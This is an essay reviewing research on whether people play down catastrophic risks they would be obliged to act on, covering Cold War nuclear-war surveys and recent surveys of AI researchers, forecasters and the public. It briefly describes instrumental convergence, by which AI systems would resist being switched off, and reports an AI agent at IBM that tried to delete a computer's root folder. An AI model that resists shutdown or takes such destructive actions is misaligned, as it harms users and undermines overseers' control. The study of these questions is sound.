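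In November 1983, an American network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath, and researchers ran dozens of studies on its effects. For a few weeks people thought about nuclear war more often, and they became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Their estimates of how likely a war was did not change, which seems reasonable, since the film offered no evidence about that. Some people called an anti-nuclear group's free telephone number, mostly for information, but few contacted the White House or Congress. People who hadn't watched also thought about nuclear war more, probably because of the publicity, so the film's own effect is uncertain. Still, nothing suggests that people reacted to the publicity by deciding that war was less likely.

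In a 1986 study, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the most important problem facing the country. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, quotes the most common explanation, that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were already problems. A steelworker might put the chance of nuclear war at 40% over the next forty years, with the same risk each year. The chance in the coming year would be about 1.3%, and he may well be more likely to lose his job. He could rank nuclear war below unemployment every year without ever underestimating the risk of war. Rendall thinks governments procrastinate in much the same way, because the danger seldom looks urgent and has no easy solution.

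### Activists and survivalists

In 1983, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared the general public with anti-nuclear activists and with survivalists, who build shelters and store food. The table combines their results with those of similar studies that Fiske reviewed.

| | General public | Activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war | One in three to one in two | Higher in some studies | Relatively high |
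| Whether citizens can prevent it | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Whether they could survive it | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| Worry | Seldom | More in some studies | Little |

Activists and survivalists both tended to think that war was likely, but they responded differently. Activists thought nobody would survive a war, and they tried to prevent it. Survivalists thought nobody could prevent one and prepared for it instead. Activists also thought that governments had created the danger and that citizens ought to remove it, whereas survivalists blamed historical forces.

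The evidence about people's sense of efficacy is firmer than the evidence about how likely they think nuclear war is. Several studies found that activists believed unusually strongly that citizens could influence the government. Activists also thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in detail. But Fiske's own survey did not find that activists considered war more likely than other people did, and another study raised similar doubts about whether survivalists did.

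If people play down a danger to avoid acting on it, those who do nothing should rate it as less likely than activists do, as they did in some of the studies. However, campaigning might also raise activists' estimates, since imagining an event often makes it seem more likely. Most of the activists had done only modest things, such as writing to a representative or donating money, and few people would need to deceive themselves about the risk of nuclear war to avoid doing those.

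Believing that protest is useless can also be convenient for people who would rather not campaign. The studies can't rule this out, because they mostly measured activism and the belief that it works at the same time, and people who campaign may persuade themselves that it works. But pessimism about protest may also be correct. If a year of campaigning lowers the chance of a war by one in a million, a woman with forty years left to live gains about 21 minutes of expected life. If she also counts the roughly 235 million other Americans who would die, the expected benefit includes 235 of their lives, so whether campaigning makes sense depends largely on whom she counts.

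Fiske likewise argued that inaction is not irrational if people are right that their activism would have no effect, and pointed out that nobody knows whether it would have one. In a later article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske warned psychologists against insisting that the public treat nuclear war differently from other political issues, which most people also do little about.

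Rendall also describes Kenneth Fuld and John Nevin's survey of students at the University of New Hampshire. In it, 44% put the chance of a nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more, and 88% did not expect or want to survive one. Over half were involved in causes such as human rights and the environment, but only 12% in anything directly related to the arms race. Many were evidently willing to give time to a cause, so the burden of campaigning can't by itself explain why they neglected this one. They may have thought their other causes had a better chance of success. They may also have avoided working on nuclear war because they found it too upsetting, rather than because of the burden of campaigning.

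### Psychic numbing

In 1962, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed more than seventy survivors of the bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him that they had clearly understood what was happening to the people around them but had soon stopped feeling anything. Lifton called this psychic numbing. He later argued that it also happens, in a milder form, to people who live under the threat of nuclear war and to those who plan for it. His theory is mainly about people who fail to act on a danger they know about but can't feel, rather than people who don't believe in it.

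The survivors had watched people die, while most Americans had only read about such deaths. People who suppress their fear of nuclear war and people who have never felt any would both tell a pollster that they seldom worry. The theory also risks explaining every answer, since fear would be evidence of a terrible threat and calm would be evidence of deep numbness.

Fiske illustrated the problem with the example of a friend who had cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend rarely worried, didn't seek support and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, while others said she was denying reality. Fiske noted that the clinicians who reported deep nuclear anxiety had not interviewed typical members of the public, and that researchers who are themselves alarmed can easily assume everybody else is suppressing the same alarm. Finding out whether people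 were suppressing it would have required long interviews with a representative sample, which apparently nobody had done.

Public concern also rose and fell. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes several cycles of activism and apparent passivity, with a long quiet period from 1963 to the late 1970s. The protests of the early 1980s came when tension between the superpowers was high. If numbness were simply a defence against an unbearable threat, it should have been strongest when war seemed closest.

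Campaigners took the idea seriously. *Scared stiff*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1986, blamed activists' frightening tactics for numbing people and recommended appealing to more positive emotions. Later research on fear appeals gives little reason to think that frightening people usually backfires, though little of it concerned dangers as hard for one person to influence as nuclear war.

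Researchers have since used the word "numbing" for different things. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) maps 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. In one, researchers measured numbing by asking whether people tried to learn about nuclear war and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it. Another scale measured "denial" as excessive optimism about humanity's ability to deal with the weapons. On these measures, a person who is merely bored by the subject could seem numb, and one who trusts deterrence could seem to be in denial.

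*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychic numbing and other biases increased support for nuclear strikes. In such research, "numbing" means insensitivity to the number of deaths. In an older experiment that Rendall cites, people rated one war as only twice as large as another, although its death toll was eight times as high. Such insensitivity could lead people to underestimate how bad a nuclear war would be, but it does not depend on what they would have to give up to prevent one.

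Only a few studies have examined how denial or avoidance relates to activism. In *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, people who showed less denial and felt they had more power over political events intended to take more action. In an experiment for the same thesis, frightening messages made women more active and men less active. This difference has not been replicated and could easily be due to chance.

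For *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl (2020) surveyed 2,050 Americans in spring 2018 and another 1,479 that summer. They measured "apathy" by asking people whether they avoided news about nuclear threats, preferred to ignore the possibility of an attack, and thought they could do little to save their own lives. People who scored high were less likely to click on links to further information and less inclined to prepare an emergency kit. Surprisingly, they were more likely to say they would start a conversation about nuclear threats, post about them or contact a politician. People who avoid a subject don't usually plan to bring it up, so perhaps some respondents agreed with whatever they read. The scale also combines avoidance with the belief that one can do little to survive, so the results don't show which of them discouraged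 people from preparing.

### Analysts and war planners

Experts have more influence over nuclear policy than ordinary citizens do, and some have more to lose by changing their minds. Rendall argues that even a small yearly risk of nuclear war makes war almost certain in the long run, and that analysts have been strikingly reluctant to face this. At 1% a year, the chance of war within a century is about 63%. An analyst who accepted the argument might have to tell her employer that its policy will eventually end in disaster.

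In a 2022 article, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined conflicts of interest in nuclear policy analysis by looking at who funds leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewing people who worked on nuclear weapons policy. Money from arms companies and from governments that rely on nuclear weapons was common. Interviewees described direct interference with what analysts wrote, and self-censorship by analysts who expected trouble. Organisations could also avoid conflict by employing people whose views already suited their funders.

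The public reads a more reassuring account than the experts as a whole would give in private, even if none of them believes anything false. An analyst who deletes a paragraph about the failure of deterrence still has her doubts, and one hired because he had no doubts was confident before he was paid. Some analysts may come to believe what they repeatedly write, but interviews are unlikely to reveal this. There is also little other research to compare the interviews with, since only eight of the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues found had studied experts.

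An organisation can also underestimate a danger without any pressure from funders. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden asks why American war planners spent decades calculating nuclear damage from blast and not from fire, which she argues would usually destroy a much larger area. An obvious motive is that low estimates helped the armed services justify more weapons, because a plan needs more bombs if each one destroys less.

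Eden instead attributes the omission to routines and expertise. In the Second World War, American air force planners saw their main task as destroying particular factories and bases with high explosives, so they employed engineers who understood blast. After the war, similar experts compiled tables of how well different structures resisted blast, which planners used to match weapons to targets. They had no equivalent tables for fire and considered it too unpredictable to calculate, so they spent little on research that might have made it predictable. The gap between their knowledge of blast and their knowledge of fire kept widening. Physicists developed ways to predict fire damage in the 1980s, but officials dropped the effort to use them in the early 1990s.

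The planners certainly knew that bombs start fires, since American aircraft had burned down much of Tokyo in March 1945, but they had no accepted way to include fire in their calculations. Wanting more weapons also explains less than it seems to, because a service proud of its bombs could equally have wanted them to look as destructive as possible. Eden's explanation makes a clearer prediction, that an organisation will leave out whatever it lacks the methods to measure, whether or not the omission is convenient. The two explanations are compatible, since officials have less reason to correct a mistake that suits them. But including fire would not have required any planner to make a personal sacrifice, so implied cost explains little here. Questioning the planners one by one might not have revealed the problem, because each could have believed in the fires while using a method that left them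 out.

### Polls since 2018

Researchers' interest in the public's beliefs about nuclear war faded after the Cold War. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, those who recently returned to the subject found no reliable, tested questionnaires. In Lytle and Karl's surveys, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at about 44% on average. In the first survey, 52% said they had put little or no effort into thinking about an attack and how to prepare for one.

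YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war* (2025) reports that 46% of 1,148 American adults surveyed thought a nuclear war likely within ten years. About 65% were concerned about experiencing one, down from 69% in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. More than half (52%) had not considered what they would do in an attack. *Making the threat of nuclear war personal*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, cites a poll in which 54% of millennials thought a nuclear attack likely within a decade, although nuclear war ranks low among their concerns.

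It is unclear how strongly respondents believed the numbers they gave. The most common answer in Lytle and Karl's surveys was exactly 50, which people often give when they have no idea. The answers also make little sense across ages. Lytle and Karl's analysis of the first survey predicts an answer of 50% for an 18-year-old and 33% for an 80-year-old. If the 18-year-old has about sixty years left and the 80-year-old about nine, the older person's answer implies a yearly risk nearly four times as high. Probably few respondents of any age had thought the question through, although older people may think the danger is that much greater.

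People who gave higher estimates were much more likely to say they would prepare for an attack or talk about the threat. But when Lytle and Karl offered everyone links to more information, those people were no more likely than others to click in the first survey and less likely to in the second. Rendall mentions a European survey in which 39% agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war and 80% agreed at least partly that the prospect frightened them, so at least 19% agreed with both. Some of them may have felt afraid only once the survey raised the subject.

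People can also believe in the danger of nuclear war without supporting disarmament. Rendall reports that Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons. An activist may see the risk as a reason for her country to disarm, but her neighbour can see it as a reason to keep the arsenal, which requires no change from him. He therefore has little reason to dispute the risk, whereas someone who accepts that the climate is warming will find it harder to avoid the suggestion that he should drive less.

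The public's response to the risk of nuclear war therefore looks more like belief without action than denial. People who wanted to escape an obligation to act would probably call the danger remote, but for decades many Americans have put the odds near even. Feeling unable to make a difference, having more urgent problems and simply not paying attention can explain most of the inaction. The studies can't rule out that some people played down the risk to avoid acting on it, because none varied how much acting would demand of them. Kause and colleagues also found only four preregistered studies in the whole field. But if such a bias exists, average estimates of the risk have remained alarmingly high despite it.

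## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public on AI risk

No published study appears to have tested whether people doubt catastrophic AI risk because believing in it would oblige them to make a sacrifice. A test would have to vary what people stood to lose while keeping the evidence of danger the same, as the café experiment in Lund did with its lunch vouchers. Existing surveys compare people who already have different amounts to lose. An engineer at an AI company who decided that her work might kill everyone could feel obliged to give up a large salary and a career she enjoys, while a retired teacher who reached the same conclusion might not have to give up anything. If having more to lose makes people doubt the risk, the engineer should give the lower estimate, but she also differs from the teacher in many other ways that could explain the difference.

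### What AI researchers believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can think that it deserves attention and also that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

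Few of the experts knew much about instrumental convergence, the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could otherwise finish its task. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard the name.

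In Field's survey, the less people knew about instrumental convergence, the more they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation may come from the handful of AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms best and were by far the most worried. It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

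Unfamiliarity with an argument could be a form of information avoidance. A researcher who suspects that an argument would make it hard to continue her work has a reason not to read it, like the students who refused to learn their risk of a disease. But researchers also leave much unread for other reasons. In Field's survey, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields or had only heard of them, although this is a textbook topic in machine learning that gives researchers no career reason to avoid it.

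Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. Field thinks they may have been defensive. But only 87 people got beyond this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. The texts also differed in author, tone and subject, and Field did not vary what readers would have to do if they believed the text.

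The best-known estimates come from a much larger survey in 2023, in which the research organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an alarmist view for granted. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments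 against AI causing extinction.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most. They analysed surveys from 4,260 people. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values.

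O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Their question measures priorities, so it can't establish that. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance this century may still worry most about fake videos, which people are already making. Similarly, many Americans during the Cold War thought nuclear war quite likely but named unemployment as the country's most important problem. So the 3% doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, and neither result shows whether anyone has lowered an estimate for convenience.

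Newer estimates are higher, at least among people who specialise in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 types of risk. For 18 of those risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophe" included financial losses of over $100 billion, a much lower threshold than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and each expert rated only the risks they specialised in.

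The experts also gave estimates for a future with "pragmatic" precautions, which were lower for every risk. Precautions ought to reduce the danger, so the lower estimates aren't evidence about solution aversion. The study is more useful for identifying who would have to make the sacrifices. The experts considered the public and AI users the most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for preventing harm. A developer who slows down as a precaution falls behind competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If the sacrifices a belief would require affect anyone's beliefs about AI, they should affect developers' beliefs.

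### Industry and university researchers

Field's results allow a rough comparison of experts by employer. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
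| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Respondents in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, as would be expected if people play down risks that would be inconvenient to act on. But at most 18 respondents worked in industry, and the margin of error is about twice the difference. Industry respondents were the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, even though that belief would be convenient for someone whose employer wants to move fast.

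Larger surveys have found clearer differences, though on other questions. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024. Among those at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI, but also slightly more likely to name job losses as their greatest worry (9% compared with 7%). Employees may trust their companies out of loyalty or because they see precautions that outsiders don't. A person can also trust a company's intentions and still expect the technology to go badly wrong.

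Researchers at the leading AI companies have more to lose than academics from action on AI risk, yet they seem to take one such risk more seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with both groups about whether AI might soon automate AI research, and so improve itself faster than people can follow. Everyone interviewed at the leading companies had engaged with the idea and said that colleagues regularly discussed it. Academics had often given it little thought, and one described scepticism as part of academic culture. Company researchers may discuss the scenario without expecting disaster, and they may have better evidence of what their newest systems can do. But the regular discussion suggests that they aren't avoiding an unwelcome subject.

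Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of 339 AI experts from industry, universities and policy work (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). After the first three surveys, the institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). Those surveys were mostly about how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society, so industry professionals could still differ from the others about the risk of catastrophe.

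Even a large and reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because people choose where to work. Suppose half of 100 machine learning graduates put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other half put it at 20%. If 30 of the calm graduates and 10 of the worried ones join AI companies, the average estimate will be 6.5% inside the companies and 14% outside, although nobody has changed their mind. If the companies then hire another 20 of the worried graduates to work on safety, both averages will be 11%. Selection can therefore produce a difference that looks like an effect of working in the industry, and it can also hide a real effect.

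A person's employer is also a poor measure of what they would have to give up if they accepted that AI is dangerous. A professor might feel obliged to abandon twenty years of machine learning research, while an engineer might move to a safety team at the same company for the same pay. Some academics also hold positions at companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) treats every such position as a conflict of interest, but points out that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it.

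People in industry may also be less free to say what they think. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) notes that industry researchers who examine the harms of their work can put their jobs at more immediate risk than academics who do the same. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but employees who have learned to be discreet may not fully trust that their answers are anonymous. As with oil workers, it would help to survey people before they apply for jobs and follow them over time.

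### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tested whether debate could settle the disagreement. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a few years. Participants exchanged arguments in teams and could win prizes for the best ones. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The table combines the tournament's AI forecasts, which Hadshar summarised with the institute, with those from the institute's account of the second project. All are median estimates for the period up to 2100.

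| Event caused by AI | AI specialists or worried group | Superforecasters or sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years (2022) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive (2022) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent collapse (start of 2023 project) | 25% | 0.10% |
| Extinction or permanent collapse (end of 2023 project) | 20% | 0.12% |

Debate hardly narrowed the gap. In 2022, four months of it changed neither side's estimates much. In 2023, the worried group's median fell by five points, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement.

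Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this stubbornness is hard to explain if the forecasters were weighing evidence impartially. They argue that it makes more sense if the forecasters were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and were freer to do so when no one could prove them wrong for decades. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The institute also lists motivated reasoning among the possible reasons the 2023 project produced so little agreement.

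The superforecasters probably didn't give low estimates to avoid a sacrifice. They were generalists, so most presumably had no career in AI to give up. The specialists were more likely to have a livelihood at stake, and some of them would have risked losing income by deciding that the risk was small. Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project and has paid for a good deal of work on AI risk, helped choose the worried participants. If those participants had a financial motive, it would have pushed their estimates up.

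The sceptics still had reason to act on their own estimates. When the specialists and the superforecasters were asked in 2022 how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. This is reasonable if the loss is large enough. Even a 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of nearly ten million lives. Someone who wanted to avoid an obligation to act would need a far lower estimate or less concern for strangers.

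When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. The sceptics mostly expected it to happen later. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A suspicious reader could interpret this as avoidance, since a disaster four centuries away would require little action from anyone alive today, but the institute found a simpler explanation in the participants' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

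Events since 2022 have not shown which side was right. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 of the predictions with what happened. Superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress. On average, they had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four tests, while specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had also thought it only 2.3% likely that AI systems would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. But across all the subjects in the tournament, the people who made the most accurate short-term predictions were no more or less worried about the long term than the other participants.

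The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it advances so fast that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The institute's summary gives only the experts' figures for this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still consider such a catastrophe much less likely.

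Superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than experts about one kind of AI disaster short of extinction. They see a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts put it at 62%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups also expected AI to affect society more than they had nine months earlier. The two groups could still disagree about extinction, but their agreement about a serious accident suggests that superforecasters aren't generally reluctant to believe bad news about AI.

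### Developers who leave known risks alone

Interviews with people who build AI products show more directly how cost affects their response to danger. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 developers at IBM discussed the risks of their AI agents, systems that can use other software to carry out tasks by themselves. The dangers they described were real but well short of catastrophic. One agent had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, and others might leak customers' data.

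The developers often put other goals ahead of precautions. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that precautions require, and twelve said that precautions made an agent perform worse. Ten said that precautions competed with business priorities, and nine said they were short of time. One explained that the more developers restrict an agent's tools, the less valuable it becomes. The developers could describe in detail what might go wrong and explain why they hadn't fixed it, so their reasons for not acting don't imply that they doubted the risks.

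When the developers ranked five risks to their own products, some ranked a risk higher because they didn't know how to prevent it. One put leaks of confidential data near the top partly because nobody fully understood how to stop them. Solution aversion would predict the opposite, because it means dismissing problems whose remedies are difficult. However, the developers were ranking how important each risk was to address, not how likely it was. They had also all worked on reducing risks already, so the study would not have included colleagues who saw no danger.

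Fifteen developers saw some risks as another team's responsibility. One said he was the "tech guy" and regulatory problems were not really his concern. This fits the earlier model in which denial depends on guilt. In a large company, it may be easier to decide that a risk is somebody else's responsibility than that it doesn't exist. The same could be true of catastrophic risk, which Lee and colleagues did not study.

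### The public and the missing experiment

Members of the public also differ in what they would lose if governments restricted AI. Someone who relies on it every day at work would lose a useful tool, while a translator who is losing clients to it might get them back. If self-interest affects belief, the first has a reason to doubt warnings about AI and the second to welcome them.

The available surveys offer only hints of motivated reasoning about AI risk. *AI experts are optimistic but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the 5,410 American adults it surveyed separately. Nearly two-thirds of the public expected AI to lead to job losses, but only 39% of experts did. Motivated reasoning could explain why the group that expected to gain more also saw less danger,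 but so could experts' greater knowledge of what AI can do and their skills, which will probably stay in demand. Beliefs about AI may also shape expectations of personal gain, since people who think it will wreck the economy are unlikely to expect to benefit from it.

The pattern reverses when the question is about a disaster. The public put the chance of an AI accident or attack on the scale described above at 35%, while experts put it at 62%. Pew and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed different people, so the comparison between their surveys is loose. Still, if expecting to benefit from AI generally made people overlook its dangers, experts should have been less worried than the public about this danger too.

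Many surveys of the public ask mainly about everyday matters. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), for instance, measured concern about losing a job to AI, receiving cancer treatment advice from a robot and falling for fraudulent phone calls, among other things. It also asked whether AI would be good or bad for health care, education and public safety. Answers to such questions can't show how likely people think AI is to cause mass death, because someone can worry about fraudulent calls and dismiss the idea of human extinction, or enjoy using AI and still expect it to end badly.

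No published experiment seems to have varied the remedy attached to a warning about AI. Researchers could easily adapt Campbell and Kay's design by giving everyone the same warning, telling half of them that the solution is a long halt to the development of more powerful systems and the rest that it is more safety research, and then asking everyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A halt is so drastic that proposing it might make the danger sound greater, so a lower estimate from that group would be especially strong evidence of motivated reasoning.

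That experiment would test dislike of the remedy. To test personal cost, researchers could recruit people who work on AI and describe the same halt to all of them, but tell a random half that they would receive full pay while it lasted and the other half that they would lose their jobs. The experiment would have to be fairly large because opinions about AI vary widely. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Field's survey included at most 18 people from industry, far too few to detect a difference of that size.

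## First-person accounts and arguments from motive about AI risk

People who argue about AI risk often guess at one another's motives, and a few researchers have described their own.

### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio began his research career in 1986 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he described how he had come to fear the technology he helped create.

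Bengio had known the arguments for about four years. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Bengio followed the reasoning but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would enjoy many benefits first, and that it was hard to design safety measures for systems nobody could yet describe. He was glad that other people studied the danger, and he kept trying to teach AI to reason, "somehow looking the other way".

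When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned better, apparently without any new principle. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the reasoning AI still lacked. He became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

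He found this hard to accept because it meant questioning the value of his work and his own sense of worth. He writes that people want to think they are doing good, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. In an interview with Time that month, he compared the experience to living what seemed a good life and then learning that he had been building a bomb.

Accepting the risk threatened his identity more than his income. Time reports that higher salaries in industry had never tempted him, and he could stay at his university while moving into safety research. No amount of money would have made it less painful to think that he had spent his career on something destructive.

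But we can't separate motive from evidence in Bengio's account, because he changed his mind just as striking new evidence appeared. Someone with no stake in AI could also have read Russell in 2019, thought the danger remote, and become alarmed after trying ChatGPT. Bengio's motives for resisting the conclusion had not obviously weakened by 2023, when he had four more years of work to regret. They may have delayed his change of mind. Measuring the delay would require comparing him with people who understood AI equally well in 2019 but had not built careers on it, and there can't have been many of those.

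His career also gave him better evidence. He had reason to think AI might soon reason well partly because he was working on the problem himself. His search for ChatGPT's failures may have been motivated reasoning, like that of the students who kept retesting their saliva after an unwelcome result, or it may have been the checking any careful scientist does after a surprising result.

First-person accounts also depend on memory, which can be unreliable. The students in Lund who were given a bigger reason to visit a café later misremembered how dangerous they had thought cafés were. Someone who has changed sides might similarly exaggerate how blind he used to be, especially if that also explains why his former allies still disagree with him. Bengio thinks biases probably still affect his own reasoning, and he asks people on both sides to avoid overconfident statements.

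### Three prizewinners and some forecasters

Hinton, Bengio's former mentor, left Google in the spring of 2023 to warn about AI. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other. But both had been watching the same systems improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be. Bengio also credits Hinton with the argument that AI will automatically surpass people once it matches the principles of human intelligence, because computers can share what they learn far faster than people can by talking.

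LeCun did not come to share Hinton's and Bengio's worry. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun, who worked for Meta when he was interviewed, argued that AI will advance gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. Among these three men, at least, employment is a poor guide to belief, since Hinton changed his mind while working for Google and Bengio was unworried for years at a university.

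People who became less worried would make a useful comparison, because a safety researcher who decides that AI is harmless may have to give up a job and a circle of friends. The nearest examples are the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project who lowered their estimates. Like Bengio, some of them cited events in the world. Their changes were modest, so they don't show how hard it would be for someone who had built a career on AI risk to abandon the idea.

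### Reasons to see too little danger

The usual argument from motive starts with money. AI companies pay well and often give their staff shares, which could lose much of their value if governments halted development. This gives an engineer an obvious reason to oppose a halt, but a less obvious reason to disbelieve in the danger, because her private opinion doesn't affect the share price. Believing in the danger would cost her money only if she felt obliged to act on that belief. Suppose she will receive $2 million in shares if she stays for three more years. Deciding that her work is too dangerous to continue would cost her the $2 million as well as her salary, so she has a strong motive to decide that it isn't. Her motive is weaker if she already owns the shares and could keep them after resigning.

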